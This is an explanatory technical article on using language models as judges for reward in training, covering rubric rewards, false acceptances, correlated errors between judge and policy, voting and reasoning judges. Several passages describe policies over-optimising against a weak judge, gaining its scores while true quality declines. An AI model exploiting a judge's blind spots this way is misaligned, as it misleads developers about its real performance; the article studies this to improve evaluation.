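GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria on answers from the untrained policy. The comparison isn't quite like for like. A verdict that has just changed is more likely than others to be a mistake, which raises the measured error rate, but requiring all three panel models to reject the criterion lowers it. The rise in the error rate during training is better evidence than its level, and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also showed a rise.

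On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising until the end of training, or close to it, so they didn't reveal this decline. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving on HealthBench at the end.

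Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability the policy assigned to the same answers without the rubric. While this gap is narrowing, the policy is still learning to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked.

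Even with the stronger training judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that judged without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. In these data every criterion had a positive weight, so a false statement lowered the score only if it made the answer fail a criterion. Longer answers can meet more criteria and also contain more errors. Mahmoud and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, supported by correlations.

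A judge can be more accurate on benchmarks and still train a worse policy. In Liu and Wang's tests of two existing pairwise judges, Rubric-ARM averaged 66.3% accuracy and Rubric-RM 63.9%, but Rubric-ARM produced the worse policy under GRPO. That policy's score on a chat benchmark rose from 52.9% to 62.0%, but the gain shrank to 2.5 points after correcting for style. Its accuracy on a test of following several instructions at once fell from 51.7% to 39.3%.

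### Telling the best answers apart

Errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most harm. Let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy that best balances reward and penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model and r(y) is the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 gains a factor of e⁴, or about 55, over one that scores 0.5. If the judge confuses two answers near the bottom, little changes, because the trained policy will rarely write either. If it confuses two near the top, the policy may settle on the worse one.

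Chen and colleagues cite a proof that over-optimisation originates in this high-scoring region. They use it both to explain why scalar reward models fail and to identify a limit on rubrics. The argument applies to both because it concerns any score that can't separate excellent answers from good ones.

A yes-or-no criterion in a rubric stops distinguishing answers once they all meet it. Suppose a rubric has eight such criteria and a policy meets each of them independently half the time. About one in 65,000 pairs of its answers will tie at full marks. If the policy improves until it meets each criterion 95% of the time, 44% of pairs will. One answer in a tied pair may still be much better, but the rubric no longer shows it. Among the remaining pairs, more of the score differences come from the judge's mistakes, and GRPO scales these up like any other difference.

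In a study of legal tasks that Chen and colleagues cite, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while direct comparisons between answers reached 0.91. This suggests that a rubric can miss a lot, but the correlations cover more than the best answers, so they support the argument only indirectly. Legal writing may also be unusually hard to divide into separate criteria.

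Some methods address this by replacing criteria during training. Chen and colleagues describe one that writes new criteria by comparing the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy. Shen and colleagues' method, described earlier, splits any criterion that most answers meet, and could serve the same purpose. Both methods require a model to identify what separates two good answers, which on a hard problem may be one wrong step.

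### Where rubric rewards have worked

Gunjal and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that training on rubrics can work in expert subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best variant outperformed a policy trained with an ordinary 1-to-10 judge by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science test GPQA. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain over an accuracy of 40%, for example, would be less than three percentage points.

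The ordinary judge received only the question and the answer. The rubric judge also received a list of criteria for each question, which a stronger model had written from a reference answer. In one medical example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The rubric states the formula, the full requirement of 780 mEq and the safe initial dose of about 150 mEq. A judge can check an answer against these figures without medical knowledge.

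Gunjal and colleagues tested how much the reference answers mattered by training on part of HealthBench and scoring the policies on 1,000 other conversations from it.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
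| Rubric written by a model from the reference | 35.9% |

Rubrics written without the reference still added eight points over the ordinary judge, a substantial gain for a method that needs no known answers. But they did only about as well as showing the judge the reference. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant clearly beats the reference-based judge, but a lead of 0.3 points hardly supports that claim.

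The best variant in the main experiments also didn't use a weighted sum. The judge read all the criteria with their labels, such as "essential" or "optional", and gave one overall score. It could therefore mark an answer down heavily for a single serious error, which a fixed sum doesn't allow. The labels seem to have mattered little. In a further test on HealthBench, the policy scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, perhaps because HealthBench rewards answers that cover many points.

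HealthBench is a favorable test for this kind of training because its scores also come from rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and evaluation, so the policy may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. This is less of a concern with GPQA-Diamond, because its questions are multiple choice and a program can usually read off the chosen option. Mahmoud and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the HealthBench gain is real. At step 450, their policy trained with GPT-4o-mini still had three quarters of its peak gain on a version of HealthBench that they describe as independent of the training judge.

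## Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

A judge that solves the problem before assessing an answer depends on its own solution being right. On some problems it doesn't need its own solution, because checking an answer takes far less skill than finding one.

### Problems with a short, decisive test

Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that it equals 83 × 97. For the very large numbers used in internet encryption, checking a solution takes a split second, while finding one is practically impossible. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives this example and another from differential equations, where a proposed solution can be checked by substituting it into the equation. The function y = e^(x²) solves y′ = 2xy because its derivative is 2x · e^(x²). This check works whether the person who proposed the solution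 used a standard method or guessed.

Some answers come with a certificate, which is extra information that makes them easy to check. Suppose someone claims that x + y can't exceed 2.8 if x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 6. The point x = 1.6, y = 1.2 meets both conditions and reaches 2.8. Adding 0.4 times the first condition to 0.2 times the second gives x + y ≤ 2.8, so no other point does better. Anyone can check the multipliers 0.4 and 0.2 without knowing how to find them.

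In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei described how some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. One of his examples is sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but little time to check. He expects AI to become much better at tasks that are easy to verify than at others. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists some practical cases. A developer can test a program by running it, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof, and a reader can click on a link to see whether it is real.

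In all these cases, a person or program can check all or most of an answer with a short procedure, without knowing how to find the answer. A bare answer to a hard science question comes with no such procedure. If the response to a question with four options is "C", the judge has to work out the question again or rely on what it remembers. A written explanation helps only if the judge can check its steps, and one of them may depend on a fact that the judge doesn't know.

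Checking a solution can be harder than solving the problem. Many programmers can write a function that sorts a list, but deciding whether someone else's tangled function sorts every possible list is harder. A single failed test would prove the function wrong, but it could pass a hundred tests and still fail on a list that wasn't tested.

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* warns against treating "hard to verify" as a single category. Some tasks have a decisive but expensive test, such as a laboratory experiment, while others, such as judging whether a historical argument is sound, have no known decisive test.

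### Hard problems and false rejections

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements of judging without a decisive test. The study used GPT-4o and 14 open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 15 models solved problems and judged solutions by all 15.

The problems came from 12 benchmarks. There were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that mostly test reasoning about short texts. Every problem had a known answer, which the judges didn't see. A judge read the problem and one solution, wrote an assessment and gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

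Each model first attempted each problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues defined the difficulty of a problem x as

d(x) = the share of attempts that reach the right answer, averaged over the 15 models.

A problem with d = 0.9 is easy for these models, and one with d = 0.1 is hard. For the judging test, the researchers took eight solutions from each model for each problem, half of them correct where possible.

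The judges accepted right answers less often on harder problems. Their true negative rate, the share of wrong answers they rejected, showed no clear trend with difficulty. Both results held in all three subject areas.

When Zhou and colleagues read individual critiques, they found that judges tended to solve the problem themselves, get it wrong and then reject a correct answer that didn't match theirs. To see how common this was, they had GPT-4.1-mini look for mistakes in GPT-4o's own working whenever GPT-4o rejected a correct answer. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found mistakes in 39.1% of these false rejections. The other 60% or so either had some other cause or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

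A simple model shows why bad solving can hurt the two rates so differently. Suppose the judge solves the problem with probability s and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let c be the chance that the judge and the answer agree when both are wrong. If the judge's success doesn't depend on which answer it is judging, then

true positive rate = s

true negative rate = 1 − (1 − s) × c.

Mathematics problems usually have many possible wrong answers, so c is small. A judge that can't solve a problem will reject nearly every answer, right or wrong, which makes its true negative rate look good. In the counting problem, a judge that got 41 because it forgot to subtract the overlap would rightly reject 37, but it would also reject the correct answer, 33.

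When a question has few options, the same approach can do worse than guessing. On a question with three options, a judge that never finds the right one and picks one of the other two at random has a true positive rate of zero and a true negative rate of 50%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why their judges scored below 50% on the hardest text-reasoning questions.

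### Errors by stronger models

The true negative rate fell sharply when a stronger model had written the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. They also accepted right answers from strong models slightly more often, so they were more inclined to accept a strong model's solution whether it was right or wrong.

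Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of error. They had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Wrong solutions from stronger models contained fewer of these errors. In the counting problem, a judge can catch a solution that adds 25 and 16 to get 31 by checking the addition. In the solution that gets 37, the only mistake is the initial assumption that the overlap consists of the multiples of 24.

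Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the effect. The comparison included only problems on which every model had given at least one answer that the key marked as wrong. If the key is wrong, a strong model's "wrong" answer may be correct, and a judge that rightly accepts it is counted as making an error. Weak models are less likely to find the correct answer to such a problem, so the judge's true negative rate would fall less for them. This seems unlikely to explain the whole fall from 68% to 17%, but it could explain part of it.

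Zhou and colleagues also tested the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before the verdict. Like the other judges, these accepted fewer right answers on hard problems and missed more errors by strong models. They also caught more errors as problems got easier, which the other judges did not. The main patterns held with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with different prompts.

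### How often an accepted answer is right

A judge's two rates don't determine how often an accepted answer is right, because this also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If b is that share, then

share of accepted answers that are right = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + (1 − TNR) × (1 − b)),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates.

A judge with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.7 accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are right, it accepts 400 right and 150 wrong answers, so 73% of the accepted answers are right. If only 50 are right, it accepts 40 right and 285 wrong answers, so only 12% of the accepted answers are right, even though the judge's error rates are the same. The table adds a stricter judge for comparison.

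| Answers that are right before judging | Accepted answers that are right, TNR 0.7 | Accepted answers that are right, TNR 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 94% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 5% | 12% | 46% |
| 1% | 3% | 14% |

Both judges accept 80% of right answers. When right answers are rare, the share of accepted answers that are right depends almost entirely on how few wrong answers the judge accepts.

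Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested a small current model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under favorable conditions by having it check short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu built the answers, so he knew which claims each one contained, and he often put a similar but different statement in place of a missing claim. The judge rejected only 0.1% of the claims that were present but accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. At these rates, if one claim in twenty were present, only about a third of the claims the judge accepted would actually be in the answers.

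Haiku didn't have to solve anything in this test because the checklist spelled out every claim. Of its 85 errors, 25 were on five of the 130 checklist lines, so a judge can be much less reliable on some criteria than its average error rate suggests.

False acceptances also distort estimates of how good a model is. If 5% of a model's answers are right, the judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.7 accepts 32.5% of them. A developer who knows both rates can correct for this:

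b = (share accepted − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimates and allows them to differ between kinds of output. However, the correction is sensitive to errors in the rates. If the developer assumes a true negative rate of 0.7 but the true value is 0.65, the formula gives 14.5% instead of 5%.

The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. A judge that guesses has a J of zero, and the correction then fails because the judge's verdicts contain no information. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) uses J to argue that balanced accuracy is the right measure for LLM judges. Unlike ordinary accuracy, balanced accuracy stays at 50% for a judge that accepts everything.

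Measuring how consistent the judge's verdicts are doesn't remove the need for known answers. Zhu computed a standard reliability coefficient and got 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts without any errors. The coefficient mostly reflected how he had built the test answers.

### What filtering gains

Zhou and colleagues measured how much filtering by a judge improves a set of answers. They had a judge evaluate all 64 attempts at a problem, discarded the ones it rejected and calculated the share of right answers among the rest. Filtering helped most when the attempts came from models of low to medium strength, because the judge could spot many of their errors and still accepted most of their right answers.

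With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5 on 181 fairly easy mathematical problems. This is one of the better cases. Across all problems in a subject, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of models.

Replacing a weak judge with a strong one helped least on the hardest problems and on solutions by strong models, where a developer might most need a better judge. In these cases, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both produced small gains of at most about 10 points.

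This is a problem for reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves while the judge usually stays the same. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are right at first, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and rejects 68% of the wrong ones. About 38% of the accepted answers are then right, almost twice the original share. Later, 60% of the policy's answers are right, but the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and rejects only 17% of the wrong ones. Now 63% of the accepted answers are right, only three points more than among all the policy's answers. The two rejection rates come from Qwen2.5-72B's results, and the other inputs are illustrative. The accepted answers are better than before, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the policy, and by then the reward hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

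### Better solvers and better judges

Early results suggested that judging and solving go together. Tan and colleagues found that models that solved more of the problems in JudgeBench were also better at choosing between two answers to them. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's performance on questions it could and couldn't answer and, according to Zhou and colleagues' summary, found a significant difference.

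Judges from 2024 did much worse on hard questions than on matters of preference. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested them on human-rated pairs of answers to Korean questions. GPT-4o agreed with the human ratings on 87.8% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 89.1%. The researchers also built pairs from science and mathematics questions, each with one right and one wrong solution by the same model, and found that the best judges of the time struggled with them.

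Newer judges do much better on such pairs. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 55.6% without a rubric in Shen and colleagues' tests, while the larger judge that Wang and colleagues trained on human reasons scored 82.0%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams may have counted contradictory verdicts differently. The scores also don't separate the effect of better problem-solving from the effect of training as a judge.

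Lin and colleagues looked more closely at whether a judge does better on the questions it can answer. The table shows some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The F1 score combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the true positive rate. The last column shows the share of answers the judge accepted minus the share that were right.

| Judge | F1, questions it answered correctly | F1, questions it answered wrongly | Excess acceptances |
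|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8% | 32.7% | 20.0 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.8% | 35.3% | 11.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.6% | 38.1% | 11.1 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.4% | 54.9% | 17.2 points |

The difference between the two F1 columns is weaker evidence than it looks that a judge must be able to solve the problem, because F1 depends on the share of answers that are right. The judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.7 has an F1 score of 76% if half the answers are right, and 21% if one in twenty is. Questions a judge can't solve are usually hard for other models too, so few of the answers to them are right, and the F1 score would fall even if the judge assessed them just as well as other questions. This may also be why Gemma 3 4B has the smallest difference of the four. It is the weakest model, so it fails on easier questions, which other models answer correctly more often.

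Lin and colleagues therefore controlled for whether the answer was right. Let G be 1 if the judge solves the question and 0 if not, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the answer it judges is right. The partial correlation between G and J is

r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)).

On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it, with the correctness of the answer held constant, was only 0.13 to 0.29 for the eleven judges. It rose to 0.41 to 0.59 when each judge had its own answer as a reference. On this benchmark, that reference improved a judge's F1 score only if the judge could solve more than about half the questions.

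A judge can also solve a question and still accept a wrong answer to it. Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% when judging other models' wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that it had answered correctly. Lin and colleagues call this figure an F1 score, but the group contains only wrong answers, so it is presumably the share that the judge rejected. Being able to solve the problem is not enough, because a plausible solution in the prompt may keep the judge from using that ability.

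These results are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues. A model that solves more problems than another is usually the better judge overall, but a model's ability to solve a particular question is a much weaker predictor of whether it will judge an answer to that question correctly.

### How the judge's ability matters at each level of difficulty

Zhou and colleagues found that the link between solving and judging changes with problem difficulty. In mathematics, it was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts. On these problems, the correlation between a model's solving rate and its balanced accuracy as a judge was above 0.9. Even so, better solvers were only slightly better judges. A model that solved about half of these problems had a balanced accuracy of roughly 70%, and Qwen3-32B, which solved about 80%, reached 75%.

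On harder problems, models that were better at solving were almost no better at judging. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems with a difficulty between 0.2 and 0.3, and Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their judging accuracy still differed by about 10 points, probably because the better judge noticed subtler errors.

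Zhou and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge is unnecessary on hard problems because performance levels off, but this holds only for the range of ability they tested. "Hard" means hard for these 15 models, most of them from 2024, so the test included no judge that could reliably solve the hard problems. The researchers suggest that a judge must reach a certain level of solving ability before it can judge such problems well. Newer models solve far more competition mathematics, so the hard problems may now behave like the medium or easy ones, while judges could have the same difficulty with harder problems.

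Being able to solve a problem helps a judge, but not every verdict requires it. A judge that can't solve a problem can still reject a solution that contradicts itself. It has much more difficulty recognising a right answer or rejecting a wrong solution that is consistent throughout.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Checking an answer against the judge's own solution works best if the judge and the model that wrote the answer make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong option, using multiple-choice results for 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another, Helm.

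On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that choose among them at random would agree a third of the time when both are wrong. The actual average was 60%. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities.

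In the simple model of a judge that solves the question and compares answers, c on a four-option question is closer to 0.6 than to 1/3. For a judge that solves 70% of the questions, raising c from 1/3 to 0.6 lowers the true negative rate from 90% to 82%. The real rate may be even lower, since questions that other models get wrong also tend to be hard for the judge.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Both leaderboards take their questions from versions of MMLU, a test that contains some faulty questions. When Son and colleagues built their own pairs from MMLU, they used only four subjects, in which other researchers had found few errors. Accurate models would often agree with each other against a faulty key, so a faulty key could make their errors look more similar than they are. It is unlikely to explain why almost all pairs of models, including pairs of weak models,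 agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge and graded the others' answers by whether they matched its own. The judge wrote no critique. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

In one example, the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When the judge and the model are both wrong, they choose the same option 60% of the time.

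| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge is right too | 56 | 78 |
| Right, but the judge is wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong with the same option | about 10 | about 5 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score according to the judge | about 66 | about 83 |

The weaker model gets credit for about ten shared errors and loses credit for four right answers. The stronger model gains about five points and loses twelve, so the real difference of 30 points between them shrinks to about 17.

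A policy trained on such a judge has little to gain from learning to solve the questions that the judge gets wrong, because the judge gives full reward to its own wrong answer and none to the right one. A judge that reads the policy's solution carefully could do better, because a good explanation may lead it to accept an answer that differs from its own. But judges that rely heavily on their own solution, including those that write depth critiques, are exposed to the same problem.

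### A limit on judges that are no better than the model

Expert labels can correct a judge's bias, but adding many cheap verdicts to a few of them helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), whose work *Balanced Accuracy* cites, state this limit in the subtitle of *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*: "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data".

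A short calculation leads to the same factor of two. It needs these assumptions:

- The developer wants to estimate how often a model is right, and experts check a random sample of its answers.
- The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on as many other answers as the developer likes.
- The model is right more than half the time.
- The verdicts correlate positively with the truth, but are wrong at least as often as the model's answers.

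If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the best correction reduces the number of expert labels needed by a share of ρ². Let q be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The most informative judge that meets the assumptions rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, which gives

ρ² = (1 − 2q) / (2 × (1 − q)).

This is always below one half. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge rejects those 100 along with 100 right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and about 560 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,000 expert labels alone.

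The limit's main assumption is about the accuracy of the verdicts, so it doesn't rule out a weak solver being a good judge. On a problem with a decisive test, such as factoring, a judge that can't find the answer may still give nearly perfect verdicts. The limit applies where checking is about as hard as solving. Because it concerns estimates of a model's overall accuracy, it doesn't directly show how useful the verdicts are as training rewards.

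Most judges will fall well short of the limit, especially when they assess a strong model. If a model is right 95% of the time, the judge with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.7 rejects 190 right answers and 35 wrong ones out of every 1,000. Using its verdicts would reduce the number of expert labels the developer needs by only about 7%.

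## What voting and longer reasoning can repair

A developer with no better judge can run the same judge several times and combine the verdicts, or let it reason for longer before each one. Repetition helps with mistakes the judge makes only some of the time. Longer reasoning can also correct mistakes it would otherwise make every time.

### Adding up repeated judgments

A generative judge may detect an error it missed the first time if it samples new principles and a new critique. DeepSeek-GRM adds up each answer's scores across all runs and picks the answer with the highest total. Majority voting only counts the runs in which each answer ranks first.

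Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of picking the right answer on each of 60% of pairs, and a 30% chance on each of the rest. A single run is right in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of cases. The table shows how majority voting changes this judge's accuracy.

| Votes per pair | Pairs it usually gets right | Pairs it usually gets wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 63% |
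| 31 | almost 100% | 1% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Five votes help slightly, because the judge is usually right on more than half of the pairs. With many votes, its verdict becomes certain on every pair, including those it usually gets wrong, and accuracy falls back to 60%. A judge that was right 60% of the time on each pair would instead approach 100%. Single-run accuracy is the same for both judges, so it doesn't show how much voting can help. That depends on the share of pairs on which the judge is right more than half the time.

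Adding up scores also counts the margins. In the four judgments on the counting problem from the first section, the right solution, 33, scored 9, 9, 8 and 4, and the wrong one, 37, scored 3, 8, 8 and 9, so the right solution wins by 30 to 28. If the first judgment, the only one that found the error, had instead given both solutions an 8, the wrong one would have won by 33 to 29. Two judgments would then have been ties and each solution would have won one of the others, but the right solution would have won by only one point and the wrong one by five.

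### What 32 judgments add

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-GRM 32 times on each pair. They shuffled the answers before each run so that a preference for the first position would average out. The table compares the summed scores with a single judgment on PPE Correctness. In the last column, the meta reward model first discards the half of the critiques it rates lowest.

| Subset | One judgment | 32 judgments | 32 judgments, best half kept |
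|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 64.8% | 65.5% | 68.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.8% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP-Plus) | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| Instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 59.8% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| Average | 59.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% |

Without the meta reward model, voting over 32 judgments adds only 0.6 points, and accuracy on code stays at chance. The judge may be guessing on each pair of programs, or it may choose consistently but be right only half the time, and voting doesn't help in either case.

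Voting over 32 runs raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy over that of a single sampled run by 3.3 points on RewardBench, 2.9 on PPE Preference and 5.3 on RMB, but by only 0.9 on PPE Correctness. More of its errors on the first three benchmarks therefore seem to be random, while on questions with a correct answer it mostly repeats the same mistake.

Voting also adds little to a stronger judge. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained two judges from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With 32 votes, the larger judge rose from 72.9% to 73.7% on PPE Correctness, and from 66.0% to 66.5% on code. The smaller judge gained 2.7 points overall, about half of them from mathematics, where it rose from 70.0% to 76.6%. A small model probably makes more calculation errors that vary from run to run.

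Whitehouse and colleagues also had each judge assess every pair in both orders. The larger judge was right in both orders on 61.2% of the PPE Correctness pairs and changed its verdict on 21.9%, which leaves about 17% on which it was wrong both times. Swapping the order identifies the pairs on which the judge is inconsistent, but leaves each of them tied at one vote per answer. It does not detect the errors that the judge repeats in both orders.

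### Selecting critiques instead of counting them

Selection can succeed where voting fails because it requires only one good critique. If only 30% of a judge's runs find the error in the 37 solution, eight runs have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. A reliable selector would keep the correct critique, even though a majority vote would usually discard it.

DeepSeek-GRM does better on PPE Correctness as the selection keeps fewer of the 32 critiques. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for different numbers kept.

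| Critiques kept | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.7% |
| Best 16 | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% |
| Best 8 | 89.7% | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| Best 1 | 88.5% | 67.1% | 65.2% | 65.2% |

Keeping a single critique gives the best result on PPE Correctness but by far the worst on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness. On questions of preference, several critiques may each raise a valid point, so keeping only one loses information. In the counting problem, one critique that identifies the multiples of 12 is enough.

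However, a selector has to identify the good critique. With only two answers to compare, choosing between critiques that reach different verdicts amounts to judging the pair again. Since the meta reward model's training labels record only whether each verdict was right, part of the gain may come from its own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, with the critiques as extra input.

The results fit this explanation only partly. With stricter selection, the combined judge performs more like the scalar reward model from the earlier comparison, which was stronger on PPE Correctness and weaker on RMB. But that model was also far better on code, where DeepSeek-GRM with the best half of its critiques reached only 50.8%. The meta reward model doesn't seem to detect what the scalar model detects in faulty programs.

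Nearly two thirds of the gain from keeping the best half came from IFEval, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. The average gain on the other four subsets was just over one point. A wrong word count may be easier to spot in a critique than a flawed argument. The best result, 65.2%, required 32 critiques and was still below the 66.7% that the scalar model reached without any.

### Longer reasoning before the verdict

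Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, so when they act as judges, they have more room to solve the problem and check each step of a solution.

Liu and colleagues tested long reasoning with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. On RewardBench's reasoning questions it scored 95.6%, the highest of the judges they tested, compared with 86.6% for a DeepSeek-GRM of the same size. On safety it scored 73.3%, compared with 88.3% for that DeepSeek-GRM. Its overall score of 84.9% was slightly below the 86.0% of the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM. They concluded that long reasoning doesn't significantly improve a general-purpose judge.

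This conclusion rests on a sample of only 300 items because DeepSeek-R1 was expensive to run. The margin of error on the overall score is about four points, so the sample can't show which judge is better overall. Whitehouse and colleagues later reported that DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.6% on RewardBench and 76.5% on PPE Correctness, where DeepSeek-GRM's best result was far lower. Differences in the prompt may explain part of the disagreement on RewardBench.

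*Reward Reasoning Model* (May 2025) tests more cleanly what the reasoning itself contributes. It compares judges that reason at length with judges that output only a verdict. Both kinds start from the same models, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and train on the same data.

| RewardBench category | 7B, verdict only | 7B, with reasoning | 32B, verdict only | 32B, with reasoning |
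|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Ordinary chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Reasoning raises the judges' accuracy on reasoning questions by 7 to 11 points and has mixed effects elsewhere. The larger judge loses four points on difficult chat comparisons when it reasons. Most of the gain on reasoning questions does not show in the overall score.

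The RM-R1 experiments suggest that the benefit can extend to preferences. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their 32-billion-parameter judge to give only the verdict and another to reason first. The reasoning judge scored 0.5 points higher on RewardBench, 3.7 higher on RM-Bench and 7.1 higher on RMB, where verifiable questions make up only a small part of the benchmark. The two versions also learned by different methods, imitation and reinforcement learning, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

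### Reasoning judges on verifiable tasks

PPE Correctness allows a comparison with the 2025 judges that wrote shorter critiques or none. The 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* has results for only three of the five subsets.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Scalar model (DeepSeek-BTRM-27B) | 68.8% | 73.2% | 56.8% | 68.8% | 66.0% |
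| Llama-3.3-70B, no training as a judge | 72.1% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| J1-70B | 79.0% | 86.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 80.5% | 94.3% | 67.4% | – | – |

The gain is largest in mathematics, where the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge gets about 6% of pairs wrong. It still gets a third wrong on graduate-level science. Reasoning can correct a faulty calculation, but it can't easily supply a scientific fact the model doesn't know. On code, J1-70B is still almost three points behind the much smaller scalar model.

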